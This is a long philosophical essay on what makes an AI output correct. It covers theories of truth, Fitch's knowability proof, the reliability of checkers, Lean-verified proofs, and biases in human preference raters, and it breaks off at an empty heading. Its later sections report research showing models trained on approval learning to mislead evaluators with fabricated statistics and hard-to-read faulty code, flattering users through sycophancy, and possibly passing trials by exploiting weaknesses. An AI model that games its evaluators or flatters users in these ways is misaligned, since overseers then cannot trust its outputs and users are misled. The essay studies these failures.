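$$\exists I\ \forall J \geq I:\ p \text{ is justified in } J$$

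At minute three, the footbridge rater has some justification for accepting corrosion as the explanation, but the evidence on page 31 defeats it. Reading page 31 still isn't enough to establish that loss of insurance is superassertible, since a councillor's diary might show that the insurer was a pretext.

Hoffmann, in *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, reserves the word "sophisticated" for epistemic theories that idealise in this way. Idealising brings them closer to realism than one might expect. Wright, in *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, describes one half of realism as the modest thought that what is true doesn't depend on what actual people believe about it, and Peirce could accept that thought.

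### Why tie truth to evidence at all?

Peirce thought the correspondence theory was nominally correct but useless. A reader who wants to know why the bridge closed can't compare an answer directly with the council's reasons, and can only read more pages, ask councillors or find the insurer's letter. If the true answer is the one that would survive all such checks, it is obvious why someone who wants the truth should make them. A correspondence theorist must also explain why evidence leads to the facts. This is usually easy. For example, the insurer's letter exists because the insurer withdrew cover.

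More recent pragmatists, among them Cheryl Misak and Huw Price, emphasise the role truth plays in disagreement. Suppose two readers sincerely give different reasons for the closure, and each has good evidence from a different chapter. Neither has broken a rule against lying or against speaking without evidence. They are still obliged to sort it out, because they can't both be right. Without a norm of truth, Price writes, "differences of opinion would simply slide past one another". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that correspondence theorists can accept this too, so the argument shows that truth guides inquiry, but not that truth consists in the result of inquiry.

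The other attraction is that wholly undetectable correctness seems to make no practical difference. If a medical summary would pass every check anyone could make, with all records and witnesses available, nobody could do anything with the suggestion that it might still be incorrect. Putnam argued against a realism on which even a theory that met every standard we have could be false. Dummett's challenge starts from speakers' ability to recognise evidence for a statement when they meet it. Wright (1982), in *Anti-Realist Semantics*, presents Dummett as asking what is explained by crediting speakers with some further grasp of what would make the statement true.

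Putnam eventually offered an answer to this kind of worry. Lizzie Borden may have killed her parents with an axe even though we may never be able to establish it. The statement that she did would be true simply because she did it, and there is nothing mysterious about a killer whom nobody can identify. This seems right, but it doesn't support the idea of correctness that no one anywhere could have detected. Evidence about the murders once existed and has mostly been lost, as often happens, whereas nothing could ever have counted against the medical summary.

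### Fitch's proof

Many epistemic theories imply that every truth is knowable. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that this mild claim entails an absurd one. An anonymous referee, later identified as Alonzo Church, had sent Fitch the argument in 1945.

Suppose that the footbridge has an odd number of rivets, and that a demolition crew melts it down before anyone counts them. Let p be "the footbridge has an odd number of rivets". Write $Kp$ for "someone at some time knows that p", $\Diamond$ for "possibly" and $\Box$ for "necessarily". The knowability principle is $\forall p\,(p \rightarrow \Diamond Kp)$. It seems to handle the rivets well, since someone could have counted them. The proof applies it to a slightly different statement:

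1. $p \land \lnot Kp$. Assume that p is true and nobody ever knows it.
2. $(p \land \lnot Kp) \rightarrow \Diamond K(p \land \lnot Kp)$. This is the knowability principle applied to the whole of line 1.
3. $\Diamond K(p \land \lnot Kp)$. So someone could know the whole of line 1.
4. $K(p \land \lnot Kp)$. Suppose that someone does.
5. $Kp \land K\lnot Kp$. Whoever knows "A and B" knows A and knows B.
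6. $Kp \land \lnot Kp$. What people know is true, so the second half of line 5 gives $\lnot Kp$. This is a contradiction.
7. $\lnot K(p \land \lnot Kp)$. So the supposition in line 4 is false.
8. $\Box \lnot K(p \land \lnot Kp)$. Lines 4 to 7 used only logic and the nature of knowledge, so line 7 holds necessarily.
9. $\lnot \Diamond K(p \land \lnot Kp)$. Nobody could know the whole of line 1, which contradicts line 3.
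10. $\lnot \exists p\,(p \land \lnot Kp)$. So, if the knowability principle holds, there is no truth that nobody ever knows.
11. $\forall p\,(p \rightarrow Kp)$. For every truth, someone at some time knows it.

In other words, if every truth is knowable, then every truth is known. Replacing knowledge with something weaker doesn't obviously help, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites similar proofs about rational belief.

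Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982 that a follower of intuitionistic logic can stop at line 10. In that logic, refuting the denial of a statement doesn't prove the statement, so line 10 yields only $p \rightarrow \lnot\lnot Kp$. But line 10 also yields $\lnot Kp \rightarrow \lnot p$, which is still hard to accept. It implies that if nobody ever knows that the number of rivets was odd, it wasn't odd, and that if nobody ever knows that it wasn't odd, then it isn't the case that it wasn't odd. Those two conclusions contradict each other, so the intuitionist can't admit that any question stays undecided forever. Williamson's intuitionist can say "not every statement gets decided", which is a weaker claim in this logic, but the uncounted rivets of a melted bridge seem to be a plain case of a question that is never decided.

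A second group of replies restricts the knowability principle. Neil Tennant applies it only to statements that someone could know without contradiction, which excludes line 1. Dummett applies it only to basic statements and defines the truth of complex ones in terms of them. This also excludes line 1, along with many complex statements that people do know. Critics object that the only reason for Tennant's restriction is to avoid the paradox. Tennant replies that the interesting dispute is whether some truths are unknowable because of their subject matter, and that a purely logical trick doesn't bear on it.

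Williamson also tried to get around Tennant's restriction. Suppose there is a fragment of Roman pottery at some spot and nobody ever knows it, and let n be the number of books now on a certain desk. Then the statement "there is pottery there, and if anyone ever knows that, n is even" is true, because its second half holds if nobody ever knows about the pottery. If the statement is knowable, then in some possible situation someone knows it. That person also knows about the pottery, so n is even in that situation. But n is a fixed number, so if it could be even, it is even. The same argument with "odd" shows that n is odd. Tennant answers that his restricted principle doesn't cover one of the two statements. If n is 13, for example, nobody could know the "even" version without 13 being even, which is a contradiction in arithmetic.

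Dorothy Edgington proposed instead that people in some other possible situation could know what is true in ours. Williamson objected that it is hard to see how they could think about our situation in particular.

Philosophers disagree about whether the proof goes wrong and, if so, where. For someone judging AI outputs, Tennant's restriction may be good enough, because few outputs have the form "p, and nobody ever knows that p". But accepting the restriction means accepting that a statement can be true even if nobody could recognise it as true.

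### When the judge changes the fact

Another objection targets any definition of this kind:

> P is true if and only if, were conditions ideal, a judge would believe P.

Suppose everybody has stopped working on the footbridge report for the night, so the statement "nobody is assessing a claim about the footbridge" is true. If an ideal judge were considering that statement, somebody would be assessing a claim about the footbridge. The judge would notice this and reject the statement. By the definition, then, the statement is false, although it is actually true. Giving the judge more time or more documents wouldn't help, because assessing the statement would still make it false.

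This is an instance of the conditional fallacy, the mistake of defining how things are by what would happen under some condition when bringing about that condition might change how things are. Wright gives the clearest example, "ideal conditions will never obtain", which may well be true even though no one in ideal conditions would believe it.

In 1982 Alvin Plantinga derived a stranger consequence by applying the definition to the statement "conditions are ideal". If conditions were ideal, the statement would be true, so by the definition a judge would believe it. That is what the definition requires for the statement to be true now, so conditions are already ideal. Plantinga suggested that the only sensible way to hold such a theory is to believe in God. Wright replies that the same reasoning would get us from "an omniscient being would believe all the truths" to the existence of an omniscient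 being, so something must be wrong with the form of the definition.

It might help to let the good conditions vary with the topic, as Putnam did with the chair in the study. Plantinga's argument then works only if the conditions for judging some statement guarantee that the statement is true. Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, found such a statement: "conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true". If conditions are ideal for judging this statement, they are ideal for judging some statement, so this one is true. It follows from the definition that necessarily some thinker is well placed to judge something, so there couldn't have been a universe without thinkers. Intuitionistic logic doesn't block this proof.

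Wright's repair is to move the condition to the front:

> Were conditions good, P would be true if and only if a judge believed P.

This gives the right result for the night-time statement. If someone did assess it, it would be false and the judge would reject it. But the repaired principle leaves open whether the statement is true on a night when nobody is assessing anything, so it no longer defines truth. It has the same form as the formula for response-dependent concepts, and Wright again insists that we be able to spell out the good conditions without just saying "whatever it takes". When those conditions hold, the judge's belief is a perfectly reliable sign of truth. Wright thinks this keeps what mattered to Putnam, since a theory that passed every test under good conditions still couldn't be false. It also allows for the Borden murders, where perhaps only someone in the house was ever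 well placed to judge.

### More than one way of being true

Truth pluralists hold that statements about different subjects can be true in different ways. In Wright's version, any kind of truth must satisfy a few principles. One is that a proposition can be true without being justified, or justified without being true. Another is that a proposition that is ever true is always true. Whatever satisfies the principles in some area can serve as truth there. Truth might be correspondence for statements about tables and bridges, following from the axioms for arithmetic, and superassertibility for statements about comedy.

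Truth pluralism is the most promising theory for someone who wants approval to settle at least some questions. Misak (2026), a critic of the view, quotes in *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist* a suggestion by Pedersen and Wright that claims about the goodness of consumer goods might be true by being the most widely endorsed. If so, an output that recommends a kettle could be correct because people approve of that kettle, though one rater's approval wouldn't be enough. The claim would also need a date, because popularity changes over time and truth, on Wright's principles, doesn't.

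Pluralism about truth needs more support than the observation that we check different claims differently. Simon Blackburn remarks that finding out whether penguins waddle has little in common with finding out whether snow is white. But Wright points out that being twice as old as one's oldest child also requires something different of each parent, and we don't conclude that it is several properties.

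It is hard in practice to decide where one subject ends and another begins, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* lists this among the standard objections to pluralism. An output might read "the council closed the bridge when its insurer withdrew, and announced this tactlessly". If the first half is true by correspondence and the second by superassertibility, it isn't clear in which way the whole sentence is true.

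### The footbridge under each theory

| Theory | "Corrosion" is the right answer if |
|---|---|
| Correspondence | It matches the council's actual reason |
| Deflationary | The council closed the bridge because of corrosion |
| Coherence | It belongs to the most coherent system built on our basic beliefs |
| Peirce | Investigators would settle on it if they continued long enough |
| James and Dewey | Proper inquiry has verified it |
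| Putnam in 1981 | Someone in ideal conditions would be justified in accepting it |
| Dummett | Someone could verify it |
| Superassertibility | Someone could justify it in a way that no further information would upset |
| Pluralist | It is true in whatever way suits claims about people's reasons |

If page 31 is available and nothing contradicts it, every row favours loss of insurance. The theories diverge if page 31 is missing, the council kept no minutes and everyone involved has died. On the correspondence and deflationary theories, the council still had its reason, and one of the two answers may be right. Peirce considered forgotten facts of this sort and thought it "unphilosophical" to suppose that investigation would never reach them, however long it went on, since people had recently learned what stars are made of. Wright's repaired principle requires only that someone at the council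 meeting could have known the reason. A follower of Dummett who limits the evidence to what people can still find would have no grounds for assuming that either answer is true.

The five readers' three-to-two vote for insurance over corrosion doesn't settle the matter under any of these theories. It wouldn't meet even Rorty's standard, because the two readers who chose corrosion are also peers, and they haven't accepted the other three's answer.

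## When an approval justifies believing an output

Someone who asks a language model why the council closed the footbridge may never see the forty-page report, only the answer, "corrosion", and a label showing that an evaluator approved it. The label might be a good reason to believe the answer, though it doesn't make the answer correct. How good a reason depends on the evaluator and, less obviously, on the kind of outputs it has been judging.

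### What the label gives someone who can't check

Evidentialists hold that a justified belief must be based on evidence that supports it. An approval is evidence for a user only if the user has some reason to connect approvals with truth, such as a published error rate or past questions whose answers they later looked up.

In 1979 the reliabilist Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) adds that the share of true beliefs should be well over half but needn't be 100%. On the simplest version of reliabilism, a user who trusts a good checker is justified even with no idea how good it is. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the idea to algorithms by proposing that a person is justified in believing an output if the algorithm would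 usually deliver good results over an appropriate range of cases.

The two views disagree about Norman, a character invented by the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, and he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks that Norman isn't justified, although reliabilism seems to imply that he is. A user who believes every output with a green tick without ever asking what the tick means is in Norman's position if the checker happens to be reliable. Goldman later suggested that people keep a mental list of processes they have found reliable and call a belief justified if its source is on the list. That explains why Norman seems unjustified, but it moves reliabilism closer to evidentialism, because people add the tick to their list only after learning something about it.

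An approval is also testimony, since the rater is in effect telling the user that the answer is good. According to Sanford Goldberg, when an informant passes on a belief that falls just short of being justified, the listener's belief isn't justified either, even if the listener did nothing wrong. The footbridge user is in the same position if the rater spent three minutes on the report. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) takes two requirements from the philosophy of testimony, competence and attention to what the audience needs. It also says that users should be able to inspect and contest the basis of an output. For that, they need more than a bare tick from the rater, such as a note to "see page 31".

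An evaluator's own verdicts can't show that it is reliable. In one story, a driver named Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and after many such notes she concludes that the gauge is accurate. She has learned nothing about its accuracy, because she never looked in the tank, and no reading could have counted against the gauge. A developer makes the same mistake by estimating a checker's accuracy on outputs that the same checker has labelled.

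### What a pass is worth

Suppose a checker passes 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. These figures don't yet tell a user how likely a passed output is to be correct. For that, the user also needs the base rate, which is the share of outputs that were correct before anyone checked them. If the base rate is $p$, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.10\,(1-p)}$$

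The table applies this to 2,000 outputs on easy questions, where the model is right 80% of the time, and 2,000 on hard questions, where it is right 5% of the time.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 1,600 | 100 |
| Correct outputs that pass | 1,520 | 95 |
| Wrong outputs | 400 | 1,900 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 40 | 190 |
| Chance that a passed output is correct | 1,520 of 1,560, or 0.97 | 95 of 285, or 0.33 |

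The checker has the same error rates in both columns. On the hard questions it passes more wrong outputs than correct ones because far more of the outputs are wrong. A pass multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 9.5, the ratio of 95% to 10%, so odds of 4 to 1 become 38 to 1, while odds of 1 to 19 become only 1 to 2.

The checker would have to pass only about 0.13% of wrong outputs, instead of 10%, for the outputs it passes to be as likely to be correct on the hard questions as on the easy ones. If a second checker with the same error rates also passed an output on a hard question, the chance that the output is correct would rise from 33% to about 83%, provided that the two checkers' mistakes were unrelated.

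Repeated attempts make it harder to notice that many approved outputs are wrong. Suppose a model tries a hard question up to twenty times and shows the user the first output that passes. If the attempts are independent, the user will get an answer about 95% of the time, and two thirds of those answers will be wrong.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes what happened when Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a proof about magic squares made of square numbers to a number theory journal. The reviewer reasoned from a base rate without looking for an error. Claimed proofs of this problem almost always hide a subtle mistake, the reviewer explained, so this one very probably did too. The reviewer suggested formalizing the argument in Lean, a check with far fewer false positives. Fukui did so, with AI agents doing most of the typing, and found that the last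 step depended on a claim the manuscript had never proved.

### Reliable at what?

The 95% and 10%, like any figures for an evaluator's reliability, also depend on which outputs it judges. A checker that passes 10% of wrong outputs overall might pass 1% of careless slips and 60% of well-written mistakes. If the model stops making careless slips, the 10% rises, even though the checker hasn't changed.

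This leads to the best-known difficulty for reliabilism. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, object that a reliabilist has to say which process produced a belief, when every belief is the product of many at once. When Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house, he is using perception, using vision, and recognising a tree in good light, which are processes that differ in reliability.

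Suppose the checker in the table gets equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Over all 4,000 outputs, about 88% of those it passes are correct. A user who believes a passed answer to a hard question could accurately describe the process behind that belief as "trusting a passed output", which is right 88% of the time, or as "trusting a passed output on a hard question", which is right 33% of the time.

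Philosophers have suggested several ways to choose. James Beebe's rule is roughly to take the broadest class that no relevant division would split into parts with different success rates. This rules out the 88% figure, because dividing the questions by difficulty changes the rate. It also rules out irrelevant divisions, such as outputs that someone checked while wearing green socks. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that the rule may keep dividing until it reaches a single output, whose success rate is either 0% or 100%, so that "reliable" just means "true". Olsson prefers the descriptions that ordinary people give, and in experiments people mostly agree on how someone arrived at a belief. However, most people would probably describe this user as "going by the checker", which brings back the 88% figure.

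In Goldman's later, more relaxed reply, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her shots at the gym and concludes that her method is reliable, though he can't describe it in detail. This seems fine as long as she keeps taking the same kind of shot, but it gives him little reason to expect the same success from the halfway line. For a user, the sensible reliability figure is usually the one for the narrowest class of questions that includes theirs and has enough checked outputs. If nobody has measured the checker on hard questions, a user asking one should be less confident in its approval, even if they can't say by how much.

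### Right answers from wrong arguments

Suppose a model answers the footbridge question with "loss of insurance", which matches a correct answer key. Its argument cites an aside on page 12 about an insurer withdrawing cover from the town's swimming pool, not the footbridge. A reader who has always found the model's citations reliable believes the answer. The belief is true and the reader has good grounds for it, yet it would be odd to call it knowledge. If the pool had kept its insurer, the model would have picked corrosion and the reader would have believed that. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier used cases with this structure to show that a justified true belief may not be knowledge.

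A reader who learns that the answer matches a key that careful people made from page 31 has a second reason to believe it, one that has nothing to do with the swimming pool. They may then know why the bridge closed. But they can't infer that the model reads reports properly, and the match isn't evidence that its argument is sound.

A method that gets one answer right can get the next one wrong. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 when the answer is 1/2. A verifier that compares only final answers gives the first output full marks, and training on that verdict reinforces the method along with the answer.

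"Correct" can describe the outcome, meaning the answer, or the process that led to it. The outcome is the right thing to judge when the user needs only the answer and the check covers everything they need from it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) describes a search for large cap sets, which are collections of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. A language model wrote programs to build such sets, other code scored the results, and the loop eventually found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Mathematicians then verified the set. Nobody needs to know how the model came up with it, because whether a cap set is valid doesn't depend on how it was found.

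It is right to judge the process when the user asked for an argument, such as a proof or a legal opinion, or will apply the method to cases nobody will check. It is also fairer when luck affects the result. A doctor who prescribes a drug that helps 95% of patients has decided well, even if this patient is among the other 5%.

People disagree about which target applies to science. The mathematician Terence Tao asked an audience how comfortable they would be taking an AI-produced cancer treatment that had a formal certificate and a successful phase 3 trial, if no human understood how the AI had found it. Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course take it. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, Hullman (2026) thinks the real worry is that the AI might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. The patient may still be right to accept the treatment, given the alternatives.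 But if it fails, somebody will have to work out why, and the certificate may not help.

### The four-colour theorem and a computer's word

Long before language models existed, philosophers were debating whether a computer's output can justify a belief. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by contradiction. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of 1,834 configurations, and that none of these can occur in such a map. The second step took over a month of computer time, and no person could check it by hand.

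In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what a mathematical proof is. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the argument:

1. Proofs, as traditionally understood, are convincing, can be put into a formal language, and are surveyable, meaning that a person can go through them and check them.
2. The proof of the four-colour theorem is convincing and can be formalized, but no one can survey it.
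3. We fill the gap by trusting a computer, and our trust rests on empirical facts about the machine and its program.
4. So running the program is a kind of experiment, and we know the theorem partly by observation, as we know results in physics.

Tymoczko concluded that the four-color theorem was the first theorem people knew a posteriori (with the help of observation) rather than a priori (by reasoning alone).

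Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's long argument is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if I can't follow it, and so is a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that trusting the computer has an empirical side but denied that this was new, since people have always had to trust their own calculations. Swart (1980) argued that all mathematical truths are a priori however people reach them, and proposed a category between conjecture and theorem. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that we know the theorem only a posteriori, but pointed out that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

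Tyler Burge's reply compares the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember having proved a lemma that morning and use it without first arguing that "my memory is generally reliable, so the lemma is probably true". Burge thinks that we are entitled to rely on memory in reasoning unless we have grounds for doubt, and that relying on it doesn't make the result empirical. He gives Appel and Haken's program the same status because it worked through the cases just as they would have done, only faster. They would lose the entitlement if they learned that the machine had malfunctioned, but they didn't need to prove beforehand that it hadn't. A good track record also gives us reason to believe a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow, but only in the way that we believe a good thermometer.

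Duede and Davey compare a language model to the genius. They imagine a neural network that has never misclassified a graph in testing and that classifies all of Appel and Haken's cases as fine. That would be strong evidence, but only evidence, because nobody knows the network's method. Its track record also comes from the test graphs, which may be easier than the 1,834 cases. But if the opaque system writes out a full formal proof, people can check it with a simple program whose every step they understand. Duede and Davey hold that people can then know the theorem a priori by relying on the checker, even though nobody understands how the system found the proof or could read it through.

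For most users, whether a belief counts as a priori or empirical matters less than these arguments suggest. The distinction concerns the kind of support a belief has, and Prawitz argues that empirical support can be the stronger kind. Someone who reads in the news that a checker accepted a proof also depends on the reporter, and every view counts that as testimony.

### Is accepting a Lean-checked result an appeal to authority?

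On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with proofs for the proof checker Lean. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman responded in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), drawing on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who accepts nothing unless forced to. Lean automates the sceptic's role. Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and become personally convinced.

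The standard comes from Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing unless he was entirely convinced of it. Mathematicians do value that kind of conviction. Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. If you try to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, you fail, and failing gives you a conviction that it's impossible, which a certificate for the same fact wouldn't give you.

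But the standard is very demanding as an account of what mathematicians know. The classification of the finite simple groups, which many other theorems depend on, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read all of it. Years after publishing an important paper, Vladimir Voevodsky found that a key lemma in it was wrong. The error had survived because people don't check a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, calls the idea that mathematics has ever had purely objective proofs "a convenient lie". If relying on others rules out knowledge, mathematicians know few of the theorems they use. Otherwise, we have to ask whether a particular authority has earned our trust.

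In one case, there were very good reasons to trust Lean's approval. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had written it with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. Experts had vetted the formal statement, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. This is almost all the evidence an evidentialist could want from a source, and anyone who doubts one of the checks can repeat it.

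Not every Lean result has this backing. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warned a week earlier that AI-written Lean code needs tests before people trust it, and that nobody had yet done these tests systematically for many of OpenAI's results. So Friedman had more reason to be cautious about those papers than a reader of the joint statement had about the Riemann hypothesis, though people describe both as "checked in Lean".

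### Knowing that it holds and understanding why

Friedman's complaint is more persuasive as a complaint about understanding. *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) argues that the purpose of a system like Lean is to separate the validity of a result from anyone's understanding of it. It distinguishes a certificate, which a machine can verify, from a proof, which a person can understand and get new ideas from. In those terms, people had a certificate of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 and were still working towards a proof. Alpöge admitted to not yet having mastered the surrounding mathematics.

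The philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could rule on the truth of any mathematical statement, and thought it would end mathematics, because people develop new concepts and methods while looking for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics. Some failed proofs have taught mathematicians a great deal, and a correct proof that nobody can learn from contributes little. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, instead values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science (*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). The two views of what a proof can offer are compatible,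 and differ mainly about which part matters more.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem comes to count as "believed to be true" only after people have read it, criticized it and absorbed it into their work. The Riemann proof is a counterexample, since experts were confident in it within a day, before anyone had absorbed it. The people who vetted the statement and reran the checks were also taking part in a social process, as DeMillo and Lipton could reply, but they were finding out whether the theorem holds, which they could do without learning why.

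Whether a person needs to understand a proof or only to know that it is correct depends on what they want to do. A mathematician with a theorem that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" can now delete the condition without understanding Alpöge's argument, but one who wants to adapt the argument to another problem has to understand it first.

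## Human raters: when approval and correctness come apart

Few AI outputs can be checked the way Lean checks a proof. For most, users rely on approval that traces back to a person who read a text on a screen, often quickly, and clicked a button. What we can conclude from that click depends on the question the person was answering.

### What developers ask raters

Raters for three widely used collections of human preferences had different instructions, none of which told them to judge whether a reply was true. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own prompts and vote for one of two models' replies. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. For Community Alignment, which was meant to capture differences in values, people in five countries chose among four replies.

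Other projects do ask raters about correctness. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators stated how confident they were that an answer or a program was correct. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had raters label individual sentences as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not requiring attribution, and then counted everything except "accurate" as inaccurate. A true sentence that no source supports would therefore count as inaccurate.

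| Question to the rater | Target standard | What a mistake would be |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply do you prefer? | The rater's own preference | Misreading a reply or clicking the wrong button |
| Which reply would help the person who asked? | That person's purpose | Choosing a reply that wouldn't help them |
| Is this answer right? | Truth | Approving a false answer |
| Does this meet the guideline? | The guideline | Misapplying it, even to a true sentence |

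Suppose the corrosion answer about the footbridge quotes the February inspection and gives a page number. A rater could reasonably prefer it to a one-word reply and rightly find that it meets a guideline requiring a quotation from the report, but would be wrong to call it true. If a developer records all three judgments under the label "correct", nobody can later tell which of them a model learned from.

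### What else moves a verdict

Accuracy has little influence on which reply people choose. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) considers two replies from the same model that are alike in features such as length and formatting, one perfectly accurate and the other scoring 7 out of 10 for accuracy. It estimates that an average user who accepts one of them will pick the accurate one only 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%. It is unclear from this figure whether users miss the errors or notice them and don't mind.

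Length has a clearer effect. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), it was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. A longer reply may answer more of the question, so this isn't necessarily a bias. Length matters less in datasets where the replies are about equally long. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

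A confident tone also seems to increase raters' approval. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo that raters approve flawed replies when those replies are assertive. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings about two points lower. This fits the same pattern, but it is weak evidence about tone because the measure doesn't separate honest caution from unhelpfulness.

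Many researchers have suspected that raters also reward agreement, and that this is why language models flatter their users (sycophancy). Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this idea on the three preference collections. They had a language model score how far each reply agreed with the user, after checking that its scores matched the majority verdict of three people on 92% of a sample. In HH-RLHF, the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which it agreed less. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the most common result was that the two replies tied on agreement, and part of the gap came from cases where the user was right and a good reply ought to agree.

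The collections differ most when a reply should not agree with the user. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader marked as invalid, the gap in favor of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own claims, whereas HH-RLHF workers only imagine having made the request. People may like being agreed with more than they like agreement in general, although the collections also differ in their prompts and models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that human judges chose the sycophantic reply only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. It would therefore be unfair to blame sycophancy mainly on human raters.

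The evidence on fatigue and working conditions is much thinner. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that a rater's state $s$, such as stress or exhaustion, changes how highly the rater values each reply. A reward model then learns from an average over the states in which raters worked:

$$\bar{p}(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)\big]$$

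Here $\bar{p}$ is the chance that a rater prefers reply $y$ to reply $y'$. More labels will bring the average close to what rested raters would say if good and bad days balance out, but not if most raters are tired most of the time. Suppose rested raters choose an accurate reply over a soothing one 60% of the time, tired raters do so 40% of the time, and three quarters of the labels come from tired raters. The accurate reply then wins only 45% of comparisons, and a larger dataset makes the reward model more likely to rank the soothing reply higher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis to test. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and preference datasets rarely record how long a rater had been working.

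### Three minutes per story

Wen and colleagues made the main attempt to measure whether training on approval widens the gap between approval and correctness. They trained one small language model on questions about the long stories in QuALITY and another on programming problems from the APPS benchmark. For each story question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and argue for its choice.

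Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. For the stories, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers through the freelancing site Upwork and gave them three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per question and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. Evaluators earned more for right verdicts than for wrong ones.

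| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions it failed.

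The evaluators were as diligent as before, using their full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on the later programs, but the outputs had changed. Arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because its "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test an evaluator thought to write. When Wen and colleagues instead trained on the full standard, R*, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that the training signal caused the problem.

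Even before this training, evaluators approved more than 40% of wrong answers to questions about QuALITY's long stories. Few people can read one of these stories in three minutes, let alone check an argument against it.

### The reanalysis

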